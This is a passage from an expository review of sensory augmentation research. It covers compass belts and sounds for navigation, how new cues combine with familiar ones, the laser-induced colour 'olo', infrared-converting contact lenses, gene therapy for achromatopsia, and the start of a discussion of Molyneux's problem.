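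He learned the positions of six landmarks in a park while wearing the belt, and of six others by a lake without it. When he stood at one landmark and pointed to another, his typical error in the park was about half that by the lake. His error in the park was already lower in the first session, before any training. In the final session, he wore the belt by the lake for the first time, and his errors there fell to about the level he had reached in the park. The belt helped only after he had walked on from the first landmark, because until then he didn't know how anything by the lake lay in relation to north. This looks more like reasoning with a compass than sensing where things are.

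The homing task gave a different result. He had to remember four numbers while walking, and the belt significantly improved his accuracy after the six weeks of training but not before. This suggests he had learned to use the signal without giving it his full attention. He didn't notice the improvement and told the researchers not to expect much of a difference. Four weeks after he stopped wearing the belt, it no longer helped, so the skill seems to need regular practice.

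The man found the belt most useful in places he knew. He discovered that his mental map was about 20 degrees out, and that a path at his campsite, where he used to count his steps, curved slightly. He also dared to cross open ground diagonally, which he considered too dangerous without the belt. But he always felt the signal as vibration and denied that his experience of space had changed. He learned to use the belt, and some of the skill became effortless, but he didn't gain the new spatial sense that most of the sighted wearers described. This may be because he already thought in compass directions, and the belt mainly made them more exact.

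Brandebusemeyer, Luther and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations of the Blind*, followed eleven blind people for seven weeks. By the end, they felt less discomfort crossing large junctions and open spaces or walking along a station platform. They were more confident crossing roads, junctions and open spaces, and most of this change came within the first week. The study had no control group, and one of the team's affiliations is the company that sells the belt.

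Because of the pandemic, the researchers could analyse the performance of only four people. In one task, the participants tried to walk 50 metres in a straight line, stopping if they strayed more than 3 metres to the side. On the first day, they averaged 48 metres with the belt and 38 metres without it, but the difference was not significant. Four weeks of training did not significantly improve performance in any of the tasks.

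A blind person who feels safer without walking any straighter could be in more danger. Some participants recognised this risk. One said that neither the signal nor her perception of it was exact enough for her to keep a constant distance from a platform's edge. But the participants' greater confidence may still have been justified, because they had all had mobility training and the belt could reassure them that they were already on course.

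### A sound that changed how far people felt they had turned

All these studies tested people who could feel the belt's signal, or asked them about it. Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, looked for an effect that remained after the signal stopped. Their device measures which way the head faces and plays a waterfall sound through headphones that seems to come from the north. The head and outer ears filter a sound differently depending on where it comes from, and the software imitates this filtering. Listeners could therefore locate the waterfall as they would any other sound, without learning a code.

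In the first experiment, 27 blindfolded people sat on a motorised chair while the software moved the waterfall by the wrong amount. When the chair turned 180 degrees, the waterfall moved as if the chair had turned only 90 degrees for one group and 360 degrees for the other. After up to 45 minutes, the waterfall stopped. The chair then turned people through various angles while they heard only white noise, and they set a pointer to show where each turn had begun.

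People who had trained with the reduced movement judged turns to be smaller afterwards, and those who had trained with the exaggerated movement judged them to be larger. According to the lines that Schumann and O'Regan fitted to the answers, the first group's judgement of a 180-degree turn fell from about 163 to 133 degrees, and the second group's rose from about 211 to 251 degrees.

In a second experiment, 15 people trained for 25 minutes, and the speed of the turns varied so that counting seconds would not help. Each person did both kinds of training, on different days. The effect appeared again, and most of it remained when people returned for the second session, typically five days later.

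Schumann and O'Regan conclude that the sound recalibrated the inner ear's sense of turning, and that the change was perceptual because people could not consult a sound that was no longer playing. This makes the study the best evidence so far that an artificial direction signal can change perception. But people may have learned during training that a certain amount of felt movement counted as a quarter turn, and kept using this new scale for their answers while the turns felt the same as before. Asking them to turn the chair until they felt they were facing the start again, with no angle to report, would make this explanation less likely.

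Even if the change was perceptual, these people didn't learn to feel north. When the waterfall was silent, they had no idea where north was. The compass gave them a sound that stayed in one direction as they turned, just as a real waterfall would. The device probably worked so quickly because it used something hearing already does, whereas the belt requires people to learn what a vibration on the waist means.

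### Four tests of whether the signal had become automatic

O'Regan and Schumann also worked with Witzel on the NaviEar, the headset that imitates wind from the north. This time, the signal was accurate and people used it in daily life. The ten participants, including Witzel, trained for about five days while walking around Paris, mostly in eight sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. They took four tests of automaticity in a park before and after the training.

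The rotated-signal test changed the code so that the imaginary wind blew from the east or west. Someone who has learned the normal code by heart should then struggle. After training, participants took longer to name the direction a sound stood for than in their normal sessions, and this slowdown was significantly greater than before training. But they did not make more errors, and the rotated code did not significantly slow them when they had to turn their heads in the correct direction.

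The distortion-detection test checked whether people had absorbed how the sound changes as they turn. They walked along set paths, and on 16 of 24 walks the sound briefly changed too slowly and then too fast, or the reverse. After each walk, they said whether anything had been wrong. They were right 55 per cent of the time before training and 62 per cent after, a barely significant improvement. Witzel and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50 per cent, but someone who said "distorted" after every walk would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The improvement may therefore only mean that people had become readier to report a distortion.

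Blindfolded people drift to one side without noticing, and the veering test measured whether the sound reduced this drift. Participants looked at a target, put on a blindfold and earplugs, and took 18 steps towards it, with the sound played through bone-conduction headphones. They veered less with the sound than without it, even before training, and training did not increase the benefit. They seem to have understood from the start that a steady sound meant they were walking straight.

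In the interference test described earlier, a false sound did not throw people off course. The sound changed too slowly when they turned one way and too fast when they turned the other, so anyone relying on it would have turned too far one way and not far enough the other.

Some of the results were in the predicted direction, and the participants felt that using the sound had come to take much less effort. But Witzel and colleagues argue that people who really felt north would have noticed about 90 per cent of the distortions. This seems right, because people would notice without being asked if their view of a room suddenly began to turn at half the usual speed.

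The failure doesn't show that adults can't learn to feel north. Five days is far less than the months or years that long-term users of The vOICe have had, and street noise made the sound harder to hear. Participants who completed more training sessions improved more on the veering test, although they all completed between six and ten sessions and the pattern did not hold across the other tests. Witzel and colleagues also point out that people in a city rarely need to know where north is. A sailor or a hiker might have more reason to learn to use the signal automatically.

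The park results also don't contradict those from the rotating chair. In the chair, people relied on a false sound for up to 45 minutes, and it altered their judgements afterwards. In the park, people had learned to trust an accurate sound and were then told to ignore it. A signal could easily recalibrate people's sense of turning when they rely on it, and they could still ignore it when they choose.

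Different people gave the strongest reports and took the strictest tests. The belt wearers who described a wider space had seven weeks of practice, but nobody tested whether a false vibration would pull them off course. If it did so even when they tried to ignore it, that would be much stronger evidence that their sense of space had changed, and not only their knowledge of where things are.

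## Does a new signal merge with the senses people already have?

One way to test whether a signal has become part of someone's perception is to see whether a false version misleads them. Another is the cue combination test mentioned earlier, which measures how much an accurate version helps. People who are more precise with a new signal and an old one together than with either alone are probably treating both as information about the same thing.

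Psychologists call a sensory signal a cue. Much of the research on combining new cues with familiar ones comes from Marko Nardini's group at Durham University, which mostly trains sighted volunteers.

### What ideal merging looks like

Suppose two cues each give you an estimate of the same distance. Both are right on average, but each varies from one occasion to the next. The standard deviation of this variation is the cue's noise, σ, and its square, σ², is the variance. If you average the two estimates, you get the most precise result when you weight each by the inverse of its variance. The weight of the first cue is then

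w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and the variance of the average is

σ₁₂² = (σ₁² × σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The combined variance is always smaller than either variance alone, because the random errors of the two cues partly cancel out. The formula assumes that the errors are independent.

If two cues have noise levels of 1 and 1.57, the better one gets a weight of 0.71. The combined variance is 2.46/3.46, or 0.71, so the combined noise is its square root, 0.84. If the noise levels are 1 and 1.98, the combined noise is 0.89. Combining the cues therefore reduces noise, relative to the better cue alone, by 16 per cent in the first case and 11 per cent in the second, compared with about 30 per cent when the cues are equally good.

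People could also switch between cues, relying on one in some trials and the other in the rest. If they choose each cue in proportion to its ideal weight, their average answer is the same as if they had combined the cues, but the variance of their answers is exactly twice as large. They would then do worse than if they had used only the better cue.

| Noise of the two cues | Weight of the better cue | Noise when averaging | Noise when switching |
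|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1.57 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 1 and 1.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.26 |

Researchers look for a gain in precision because a person who switches between cues can also appear to weight them sensibly. Only averaging the cues should make someone more precise than they are with their better cue alone.

### Why the gain is easy to miss, and easy to invent

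Experimenters estimate noise indirectly, by asking people hundreds of times which of two objects is farther away or heavier and seeing how often they get it wrong. This estimate has its own error, which can easily be larger than a gain of 11 per cent. *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the chance of detecting a real gain in a single person was only about 50 per cent, even with 344 judgements for each cue and for the pair.

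Researchers can also find a gain that doesn't exist. Suppose Ann has a noise level of 1 for hearing and 3 for sight, while Ben has the reverse. The group average is 2 for each sense. If both people use only their better sense when they have two cues, the average with both cues is 1, which looks like a huge gain although neither person has combined anything. The mistake is to compare performance with the group's better cue instead of each person's better cue.

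Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, simulated experiments on 30 people who never combined cues. Comparing each person with their own better cue kept false gains in precision below 5 per cent, but with the wrong comparison up to 100 per cent of the experiments showed a gain. They found that most published studies, including some of their own, had used the wrong comparison. The experiments described below used the right one.

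### Learning to hear distance

Negen, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision*, trained twelve adults to find a cartoon whale in a virtual sea. The whale hid between 10 and 35 metres away, and participants heard a click followed by an artificial echo, which came after 57 milliseconds at 10 metres and 200 milliseconds at 35 metres. Twelve other people who tried this without training did worse than they would have by always pointing to the middle of the range, so the skill was new. The visual cue was a patch of bubbles, widest where the whale was most likely to be.

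The experiment took five sessions of about an hour. After two sessions, mostly spent learning the sound, participants were more precise with both cues than with their better cue alone. This was still true when the clicks changed to a pitch they hadn't trained with. In the last session, the patch of bubbles became longer, and so less informative, for half of the participants, and shorter, and so more informative, for the others. All twelve changed how much they relied on it in the right direction, although they got no feedback on trials with both cues. If they had only learned a fixed rule, such as pointing halfway between the two estimates, they would not have adjusted.

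On average, the variance of participants' errors was 16 per cent lower with both cues than with the better one alone. Ideal averaging would have lowered it by about 38 per cent. Participants may have fallen short because they had not yet learned exactly how reliable the sound was, or because they did not always treat the sound and the bubbles as information about the same whale. The main results also held for another group, who felt a vibration on the wrist that was stronger when the whale was farther away.

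These results contrast with an earlier study by Goeke and colleagues, in which people used the feelSpace belt and their inner ear to judge how far they had turned. Using both did not make them more precise, and they seemed to rely on whichever they felt was more accurate. Negen and colleagues suspect this was because they got no feedback, and people need to find out how wrong a signal tends to be before they can weight it properly. This is plausible, but the belt may also be harder to use.

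The adults learned the echo in a few hours, which was surprisingly fast. Nardini (2021) explains in *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space* that children often don't combine even familiar cues until they are about ten. Some theorists had concluded that a person of any age needs about ten years of experience with a particular pair of cues. The adults learned so much faster that they must have brought something to the task that young children lack. Children who gain their sight late face a similar problem with two natural senses.

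But people could have combined these cues by reasoning. The bubbles showed how uncertain the whale's position was, so someone might think, "The echo suggests 20 metres and the patch is centred on 24, so I'll say 22." *Multisensory Perception and Decision-Making With a New Sensory Skill* (Negen, Bird and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having people remember a string of digits while they judged distance. It also used a visual cue whose uncertainty came from the limits of participants' eyesight. Over ten sessions, 12 of 14 people learned the echo, and remembering digits hardly interfered with their use of it. Participants were again more precise with both cues, though the improvement was smaller than the ideal, and they could make easy decisions faster.

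So the participants probably weren't talking themselves through the task. But they did not show forced fusion, which would have made it hard to notice a change when the echo signalled "farther" and the picture "nearer" by the same amount.

The new cue doesn't have to resemble anything natural. In *Newly learned novel cues to location are combined with familiar cues*, Aston, Beierholm and Nardini (2022) taught 40 people to find an octopus hidden along a screen. Four groups of ten each learned one new cue to its position: the colour of some lines, the angle between lines, the shape of ovals or the height of bars. The familiar cue was a scatter of symbols centred on the octopus. By the third session of about 90 minutes, every group was more precise with both cues than with the better cue alone, though again by less than the ideal. Two other groups each learned a pair of new cues, and only one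 pair improved precision, so learning two codes for the same thing doesn't guarantee that people will combine them.

### Seventy-eight people and a new tone

These experiments had only ten to twelve people in each group, and none compared a new cue with a familiar one in the same people. Scheller and colleagues made that comparison with 78 participants, who saw a square of dots twice, at two simulated distances, and said whether it was nearer or farther the second time. The familiar cues were the size of the square and binocular disparity, the difference between the images in the two eyes. The new cue was the pitch of a tone, which rose with distance for some participants and fell for others, so that an existing association between pitch and distance couldn't explain the results.

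Participants trained with the new cue for an hour, completing 336 trials. Even a 10 cm change in distance shifted a tone of about 600 Hz by only about 5 Hz. The analysis of the new cue left out ten people who couldn't hear such small differences in pitch well enough and two who had learned the code backwards.

In three further sessions, the experimenters looked for three markers of normal perception. They first checked whether people were more precise with both cues than with the better cue alone. Then they made disparity less reliable by jittering the dots, to see whether people would rely on it less. They measured this reliance by making the two cues conflict slightly and recording which one people's judgements followed. Finally, they reversed the relation between the cues, which should make people less precise if they had learned the original relation.

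| Marker | Disparity and size | Disparity and new tone |
|---|---|---|
| More precise with both cues | 52 of 70 people | 31 of 63 |
| Relied less on disparity when it was noisy | 56 of 60 | 50 of 55 |
| Less precise when the relation was reversed | 57 of 59 | 50 of 59 |

The group was more precise with the familiar cues together than with the better one alone, and its performance did not differ significantly from the ideal. Adding the new tone did not improve the group's precision, which fell significantly short of the ideal. But people adjusted how much they relied on the tone about as well as they did with size, and their adjustments matched the formula's predictions.

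The second and third markers show that people had learned the code and had a good idea of how far to trust it. They don't show merging, because someone who switches between cues will also use the tone more often when disparity is poor and make more mistakes when the tone points the wrong way. Scheller and colleagues suggest that many people did switch.

But they can't all have switched between the cues in the ideal proportions. The typical person's poorer cue was 1.98 times as noisy as the better one, so switching that way would have made their responses about 26 per cent noisier than using the better cue alone. The group did about as well with both cues as with the better one. Perhaps most people relied mainly on their better cue, or some averaged the cues while others switched, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

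### Two kinds of people, or noise around zero?

Scheller and colleagues conclude that people differ in whether they combine a new cue with a familiar one. But 31 of the 63 people in the experiment appeared to gain from combining the cues, which is about what we would expect if nobody combined them. Each person's measured gain would then be measurement error, equally likely to fall above or below zero, so about half would appear to gain.

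The results with familiar cues give an idea of how large the measurement errors were. Although the group did nearly as well as possible, 18 of 70 people appeared not to gain from the cues. If all 70 really gained the 16 per cent that is ideal for the typical person, the errors must have had a standard deviation of about 24 per cent to push a quarter of them below zero. With errors that large for the new tone, about 42 of the 63 people should have appeared to gain if everyone combined the cues ideally, and about 37 if half did. This rough calculation suggests that the result is hard to reconcile with everyone combining the cues, but it doesn't show whether half of them did or none.

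Other comparisons in the study don't support a division into two kinds of people either. Seventeen participants had cues of similar enough quality that ideal averaging would have given them a gain of at least 17 per cent. Eight appeared to gain and nine did not. Gaining from the new cue was also almost unrelated to gaining from the familiar ones. Of the 60 people with usable data on both pairs of cues, 23 gained from both, compared with the 22 we would expect if the two were unrelated.

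The best evidence for lasting differences between people is a retest on a later day with no further training. Scheller and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each measure came from these stable differences. For noise with the tone alone, the share was 85 per cent, so some people are consistently better at hearing small changes in pitch. For the gain from combining the tone with disparity, it was 21 per cent. One statistical test found this share significant (p < 0.001), but a test that shuffled the data narrowly did not (p = 0.056), and the model behind the estimate sometimes failed to converge.

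So about four-fifths of the variation in the gains was not stable. The gains could still be real, since the stable share was only 24 per cent even for the familiar cues, which the group clearly did combine. A gain is the difference between two noisy measurements, so it is harder to measure than either. One person's score is therefore weak evidence of whether that person combines cues, and the conclusion that the variation largely reflects true differences between people is too strong. Testing that conclusion would take many more trials per person, with cues of equal quality.

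### How to judge whether a signal has joined perception

Precision alone can't show where in the mind or brain two signals come together. The framework that Nardini and colleagues propose therefore adds brain activity and experience, as mentioned earlier. Its three parts work as follows:

- **Perceptual function.** Experiments like those above measure whether a new signal improves precision, whether people weight it by its reliability, and whether they can still set it aside.
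- **Brain representations.** Researchers scan people while they use the new signal, and train a computer to work out from the pattern of brain activity which distance it indicated. They then look for areas where the new and familiar cues have become a single estimate.
- **Subjective experience.** In a micro-phenomenological interview, the interviewer helps someone describe one particular moment in detail, including what they noticed first and what came next.

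On this framework, a fully integrated signal would, like a familiar cue, give the ideal gain in precision, merge with the other cue in early sensory areas, and feel like part of one experience. The interviews in which people reported coming to experience a sound and a sight together are an early example of the last of these changes.

The brain evidence is even more preliminary. In one participant, a computer program could decode visual depth from activity in primary visual areas, the new sound from primary auditory areas, and the two together from a wider region that included secondary areas. But we would expect auditory cortex to distinguish different sounds whether or not the listener takes them to mean distance. It would be more informative if a program trained to decode distance from visual trials could also do so when the person only heard the sound.

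Nardini's review describes scans in which adults and children aged 10 to 12 combined familiar visual cues to the slant of a surface in early visual areas, even while doing a different task. Children aged 6 to 10 did not. If adults combined a new signal with a familiar one in this way, it would be good evidence that the merging had become automatic. Bringing the three kinds of evidence together is difficult in practice, because an interview is most accurate about a single moment, while brain scans usually average activity over a longer time.

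Signals can also affect each other without merging. In recalibration, one signal corrects another, as when the false compass sound changed how far people felt they had turned. According to Nardini, a learner has to calibrate the signals, weight them properly and develop efficient brain circuits for combining them. In these experiments, adults calibrated and weighted a new signal within hours, but it is much less clear that they had developed such circuits.

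### What longer training has achieved so far

Nardini and colleagues predict that a new signal will behave like a familiar one after long, well-designed training. Marc Ernst got an early result that looked encouraging in 2007, when he taught people an artificial link between how bright an object was and how stiff it felt. According to Kristiansen and colleagues, 3 of 12 people showed signs of combining the two before an hour of training, and 11 did afterwards.

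Kristiansen and colleagues taught people a new visual cue to weight, the slope of lines printed on a jar. Participants judged which of two jars was heavier. After about an hour of training, 16 of 30 people were more precise when they could both see the lines and feel the weight, but the group as a whole was not. With a familiar visual cue, the amount of sand in a clear jar, 24 of 30 other people were more precise when they had both cues, and so was the group as a whole.

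Six more people then trained with the lines for 12 hours. Two showed a clear gain before training and two showed one afterwards, but only one person was in both pairs. Because the method detects a real gain in an individual only about half the time, these results are compatible with anything from little change to a substantial improvement.

Training also made most of the six much better at reading the lines, which became the better cue for all of them. The poorer cue went from about 1.5 times as noisy as the better one to about 1.9 times as noisy, which by the formula shrinks the ideal gain from 17 to 12 per cent. Longer training can therefore make merging harder to detect by improving people's reading of the new signal, unless the experimenters match the cues again afterwards.

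The same six people also took a test based on the size-weight illusion, like the one in which people judged an object lighter when its pitch signalled a light one. They lifted two jars of equal weight, one marked with lines that signalled a light jar and the other with lines that signalled a heavy one. Before training, the lines made no difference. Afterwards, two people felt the "light" jar as heavier, so for them the lines affected felt weight as size does. This is more impressive than the gains in precision because reasoning about the lines can't easily explain it. One participant made the opposite judgement, and the other three showed no clear effect. The result needs repeating with more people, but it suggests that a learned code can become automatic in some adults after about 12 hours of training.

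Longer courses have concentrated on the skill itself. In *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) gave people 20 two-hour sessions of echolocation over ten weeks, teaching them to judge size, orientation and layout from the echoes of clicks. The training altered early sensory areas of the brain. In *Navigation and perception of spatial layout in virtual echo-acoustic space*, sighted people got faster at finding their way through virtual mazes by echo over ten weeks, and did equally well in mazes they had not trained on. The skill therefore generalised, but this doesn't show whether echoes would sharpen what the same people could see.

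## Can adults be given a new colour or see invisible light?

The devices described so far send their signal through the skin or the ear, and users have to learn what it means. Researchers can also change what the eye sends to the brain. They can stimulate its cells in a pattern that ordinary light never produces, convert invisible light into visible light before it enters the eye, or repair cells that have never worked. The signal then travels along the usual route for sight, so an adult might gain a new percept without learning a code.

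Colour vision depends on three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells we use in daylight. S, M and L cones respond most to short, medium and long wavelengths. One type alone can't register colour, because a dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to can produce the same response as a brighter light at another. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon explains that other cells in the retina extract the ratios between the cone types' responses and send them to the brain. But the sensitivities of the three types overlap, so any light that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both. Some ratios therefore never occur in ordinary vision, including the one in which only M cones respond.

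### A laser aimed at single cones

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce that missing ratio. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified each one's type. An infrared scanner tracked eye movements while a laser delivered about 100,000 flashes a second, each aimed at a chosen cone. Participants looked at a fixed point and saw a coloured square slightly to one side of it, nearly twice as wide as the full moon.

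When the laser targeted only M cones, people saw an intense blue-green. Fong named it "olo" because the ideal responses of the L, M and S cones would be 0, 1 and 0. The five participants, three of whom co-wrote the paper, described the colour in words such as "teal" and "green, a little blue".

Participants measured olo by comparing it with an adjustable light. The two appeared in turn in the same square, each for a second, and participants turned dials until they looked the same. The adjustable light had nearly all its energy at one wavelength, which made it as saturated (as far from white or grey) as natural light of that hue can be. An ordinary teal can be matched by adding white to such a light. Participants instead had to add white to olo before it matched the adjustable light, at wavelengths of 501 to 512 nanometres, which shows that olo lies outside the natural range.

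As a control, the researchers aimed the flashes two cones away from their targets on randomly chosen trials. The square then took on the laser's own colour, as it should if the effect depended on hitting the right cones. The same green laser could therefore produce either olo or its own colour, depending on which cones it stimulated. Participants could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background of equal brightness, but could only guess when the laser missed its targets.

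However, Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured went into the targeted cone, and the rest into its neighbours. One participant's cones were 60 per cent L, 32 per cent M and 8 per cent S. If the stray light spread evenly, each M cone in that eye caught about 2.6 times as much light as each L cone. Ideally, the L cones would have caught none. The researchers also asked people to match the part of the square that looked least like the laser's own colour, so the matches describe the best patches of olo, not the average.

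The experiment also shows how much vision depends on change. If the laser keeps every cone at a constant level, the colour fades to nothing within ten seconds. The system therefore has to switch cones on and off as the eye drifts over the edges of the square, about a thousand times a second.

### Is olo a new colour?

Mollon says that olo is not a new hue, and probably not even a colour that nobody had seen before. Staring at the complementary colour before looking at a blue-green light can also push the retina's ratio-extracting cells outside their normal range. Experiments are needed to show whether this old method can match olo. In Khalil's BBC report, *Scientists claim to have discovered 'new colour' no one has seen before*, the vision scientist John Barbur likewise calls the claim of a new colour "open to argument".

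Ren Ng, one of the co-authors who saw olo, replied with an analogy. If you had only ever seen pale pink and a colleague wore a shirt of the most intense pink imaginable, people would say it was a new colour and call it red. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a difference in saturation can never amount to a new colour. But red is pink with the white taken out, so the analogy suggests that olo is to teal as red is to pink, which is more or less what Mollon says.

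Fong and colleagues point out that the older method gives only a brief impression that is hard to measure, while the laser can sustain the colour. That makes olo easier to study, but doesn't show that no one had glimpsed it before.

Both sides agree that olo looks blue-green, so whether to call it new is partly a matter of wording. In Science Friday's *A Precisely Pointed Laser Allows People To See New Color 'Olo'* (2025), Ng recalls being able to name the colour right away. The science writer Philip Ball thinks it is fair to call olo new, but adds that the brain evidently interprets the strange signal within its usual frame of reference. People needed no training to see olo, which looked like a stronger version of a familiar colour.

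### Contact lenses for infrared light

Infrared light is invisible because its photons carry too little energy to trigger the pigments in the eye reliably. *Near-infrared spatiotemporal color vision in humans enabled by upconversion contact lenses* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, *Cell*, May 2025) describes soft contact lenses that get round this with nanoparticles that absorb infrared light and emit visible light. According to Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light*, the lenses convert wavelengths of 800 to 1,600 nanometres into the visible range of 400 to 700. A photon at 1,000 nanometres carries about 1.2 electronvolts and a green one about 2.3, so a particle has to absorb at least two of these infrared photons to emit one green photon. This rarely happens in dim light, and Physics World (2025) reports that the lenses work only with fairly bright infrared sources, such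 as the LEDs in the study.

People wearing the contact lenses could detect flashing infrared signals similar to Morse code and tell which direction the light came from. In Lab Online's *Contact lens breakthrough lets humans see infrared light*, Tian Xue, the neuroscientist who led the work, says that "without the contact lenses, the subject cannot see anything". The lenses are transparent, so wearers also see ordinary light. They detected the signals even better with their eyes shut, because near-infrared light passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light, which would otherwise interfere.

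The lenses can also turn different infrared wavelengths into different colours, which Optics and Photonics News' *Infrared Contacts Promise Super-Human Vision* lists as red, green and blue. This makes them a form of sensory augmentation, but the light that reaches the retina is ordinary visible light. When that light is green, the cones respond as they would to a green lamp. The wearer sees a familiar green and has to know what it stands for, as someone reading a weather map has to know that red means hot.

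Practice seems unlikely to change this, even if sensorimotor theory is right. The converted light mostly follows the laws of sight, since it shifts when the wearer looks around and disappears behind anything that blocks infrared. The one clear exception is that it stays visible when the wearer's eyes are shut. Long-term wearers might come to experience infrared differently because of this, but one unfamiliar law among many familiar ones is a weak reason to expect that.

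Fu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, describe a newer device, an eyeglass that weighs 23 grams and responds to wavelengths beyond 2,000 nanometres. They criticise earlier lenses for covering a narrow range of wavelengths and needing intense light. In their device, infrared light frees electric charges in a layer of tiny crystals, and these charges power a layer that emits visible light. A small flow of charge gives red light, and a larger flow adds cyan. Fu and colleagues calculate that small changes in the infrared are over a hundred times easier to discriminate with this device than with one that only gets brighter or dimmer, because the eye is better at telling colours apart than levels of brightness.

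But shorter wavelengths and brighter light both increase the flow of charge, which determines both the colour and the brightness the wearer sees. A dim source at a short wavelength could therefore look exactly like a bright one at a longer wavelength. A single type of cone has the same problem. The eyeglass gives its wearer a sensitive measure of one quantity, which could be very useful, but it is less than the "full-color vision" the paper describes.

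The information people get from sight and the quality of what they experience can evidently change separately. Wearers of the lenses learn something new about their surroundings, but in colours they have seen all their lives. Seeing olo gives people no information about their surroundings, because nothing outside the laboratory has that colour, yet the experience goes a little beyond any they have had. Neither gives people a fully new quality, one as different from everything they had seen before as red is from grey.

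### Colour after a life in grey

People with achromatopsia, an inherited condition, come closest to that situation. Their cones don't work from birth, so they see by day with their rods, the cells that other people use mainly in dim light. All rods have the same sensitivity to wavelength, so people with achromatopsia see only shades of grey, and their vision is blurry. They know from others that tomatoes are red, but have never seen the difference between red and grey. Their case is more extreme than that of people born with cataracts, whose working cones receive some coloured light through the clouded lens.

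McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, studied four patients with a fault in CNGA3, a gene that cones need to respond to light. Each had received a working copy of the gene in one eye, so the researchers could compare the treated eye with the untreated one. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the tests took place one to three years after treatment.

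The patients could detect a coloured stimulus with the treated eye but not with the untreated one. Yet McKyton and colleagues found that each colour generally looked as light or dark to one eye as to the other, as one would expect if the rods still determined lightness. So the treated eye was detecting something other than a difference in lightness.

The researchers also asked patients to search for a coloured item among others. To someone with ordinary colour vision, a red item stands out among green ones, however many green ones there are. The patients searched slowly and took longer as the number of items grew. Evidently they could find the colour by searching for it, but it didn't stand out to them.

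In Glance (2023), an eye-care newsletter, the patients say that a red stimulus "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background". McKyton told Drug Discovery News that one patient had described the stimulus as being on a different level from the screen, "like a different dimension".

This could be a new quality. The patients had no experience of colour, so they may have borrowed words for shine and depth to describe it. Or the new signal may have made red things look shiny or raised, which are qualities that people can see with rods alone. The patients also knew which eye doctors had treated, and probably hoped for colour. Their success at detecting colours with that eye shows that the difference was real, but it doesn't tell us what the difference looked like to them.

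The patients may have seen so little partly because rods stay active in daylight in people with achromatopsia and could mask the signal from the treated cones. ScienceAlert suggests that the patients could detect red because rods barely respond to long wavelengths. The brain may also have lost some of its capacity for colour after so many years without it, and Medical Xpress reports little sign that the patients' brains had adapted since the treatment.

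If the treated cones send a strong signal that the brain can't use, adults may be unable to gain a new quality of this kind. But if the signal is weak, the patients' limited colour vision is little evidence about adult brains, and the trials suggest that the signal is often weak or absent. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia*, a review, describes a trial in 23 people with a fault in another cone gene, CNGB3. Colour vision improved in only six, although 21 gave better answers on a quality-of-life questionnaire. Another review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, found no consistent sign that the treatment in this trial worked.

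Brain scans give similar results. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* compares four treated children aged 10 to 15 with nine untreated patients and 28 people with normal sight. Using images that only cones could detect, the researchers found strong evidence of new signals in the visual cortex of two of the four children. So the brain can receive cone signals after at least ten years without them, but treatment doesn't reliably supply them.

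### Testing for a new dimension of colour

The laser system could avoid the problem of a weak treatment because researchers control the signal directly. People with the severe form of red-green colour blindness have two working types of cone instead of three. Ng's group has begun to stimulate some of their cones as if those cells contained the missing pigment, which would send the brain a third colour signal. The group also hopes to give people with normal colour vision a fourth signal. If either experiment produced a new colour quality, it would be a far larger change than olo.

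Some evidence from animals is encouraging. Researchers at the University of Washington used gene therapy to give colour-blind adult squirrel monkeys a third cone pigment. The monkeys then passed colour tests they had always failed and, as far as the researchers could tell, did so right away. But monkeys can't tell us whether red looked like a new colour to them or like an odd shade of yellow. Fong and colleagues see this as a reason to try the laser method with people, who can describe what they experience.

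One of several tests Ng proposes is whether people who needed only two lights to match every colour now need three. This would show that they were receiving more information, but they could pass even if the extra signal only made some things shimmer. Another test is whether a red apple immediately stands out on a green tree. The patients with achromatopsia were slow at a very similar search.

The most revealing test may be whether people see the colours of the rainbow in their natural order, with orange between red and yellow. To most people, orange looks like both its neighbours. Because someone could memorise the order, it would be better to show people unnamed patches and ask which two look most alike. If their answers put the newly visible colours in the same arrangement that other people see, the new signal would have joined the rest of their colour experience, which goes well beyond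 detecting it.

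## Do newly sighted people recognise by sight what they knew by touch?

The patients with achromatopsia had seen shapes all their lives and lacked only colour. People born blind know shapes by touch. If surgery gives them sight, they might recognise those shapes by eye, or they might have to learn them again by sight. Psychologists call it cross-modal transfer when someone uses through one sense what they learned through another.

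The Irish scientist and politician William Molyneux put the question to the philosopher John Locke in a letter of July 1688, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux’s Problem* reproduces. He imagined a man born blind who can tell a globe from a cube of about the same size by touch. If the man gained his sight and saw the two objects on a table, could he say which was which before touching them? Molyneux also asked whether the man would know by sight that he couldn't reach them if they were 20 or 1,000 feet away. Locke never answered this letter. In 1693 Molyneux sent a shorter version without the part about distance, and Locke printed it the next year in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

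### Why Locke said no and Leibniz said yes

Schwenkler (2013), in *Do things look the way they feel?*, compares shape with two other cases. Anyone who can tell which of two tones is longer can also tell, without further learning, whether a tone lasts longer than a flash. But nobody can tell how a banana tastes by looking at it unless they have learned the connection. The dispute is about whether matching seen shapes to felt ones is more like comparing durations or more like knowing a banana's taste from its look.

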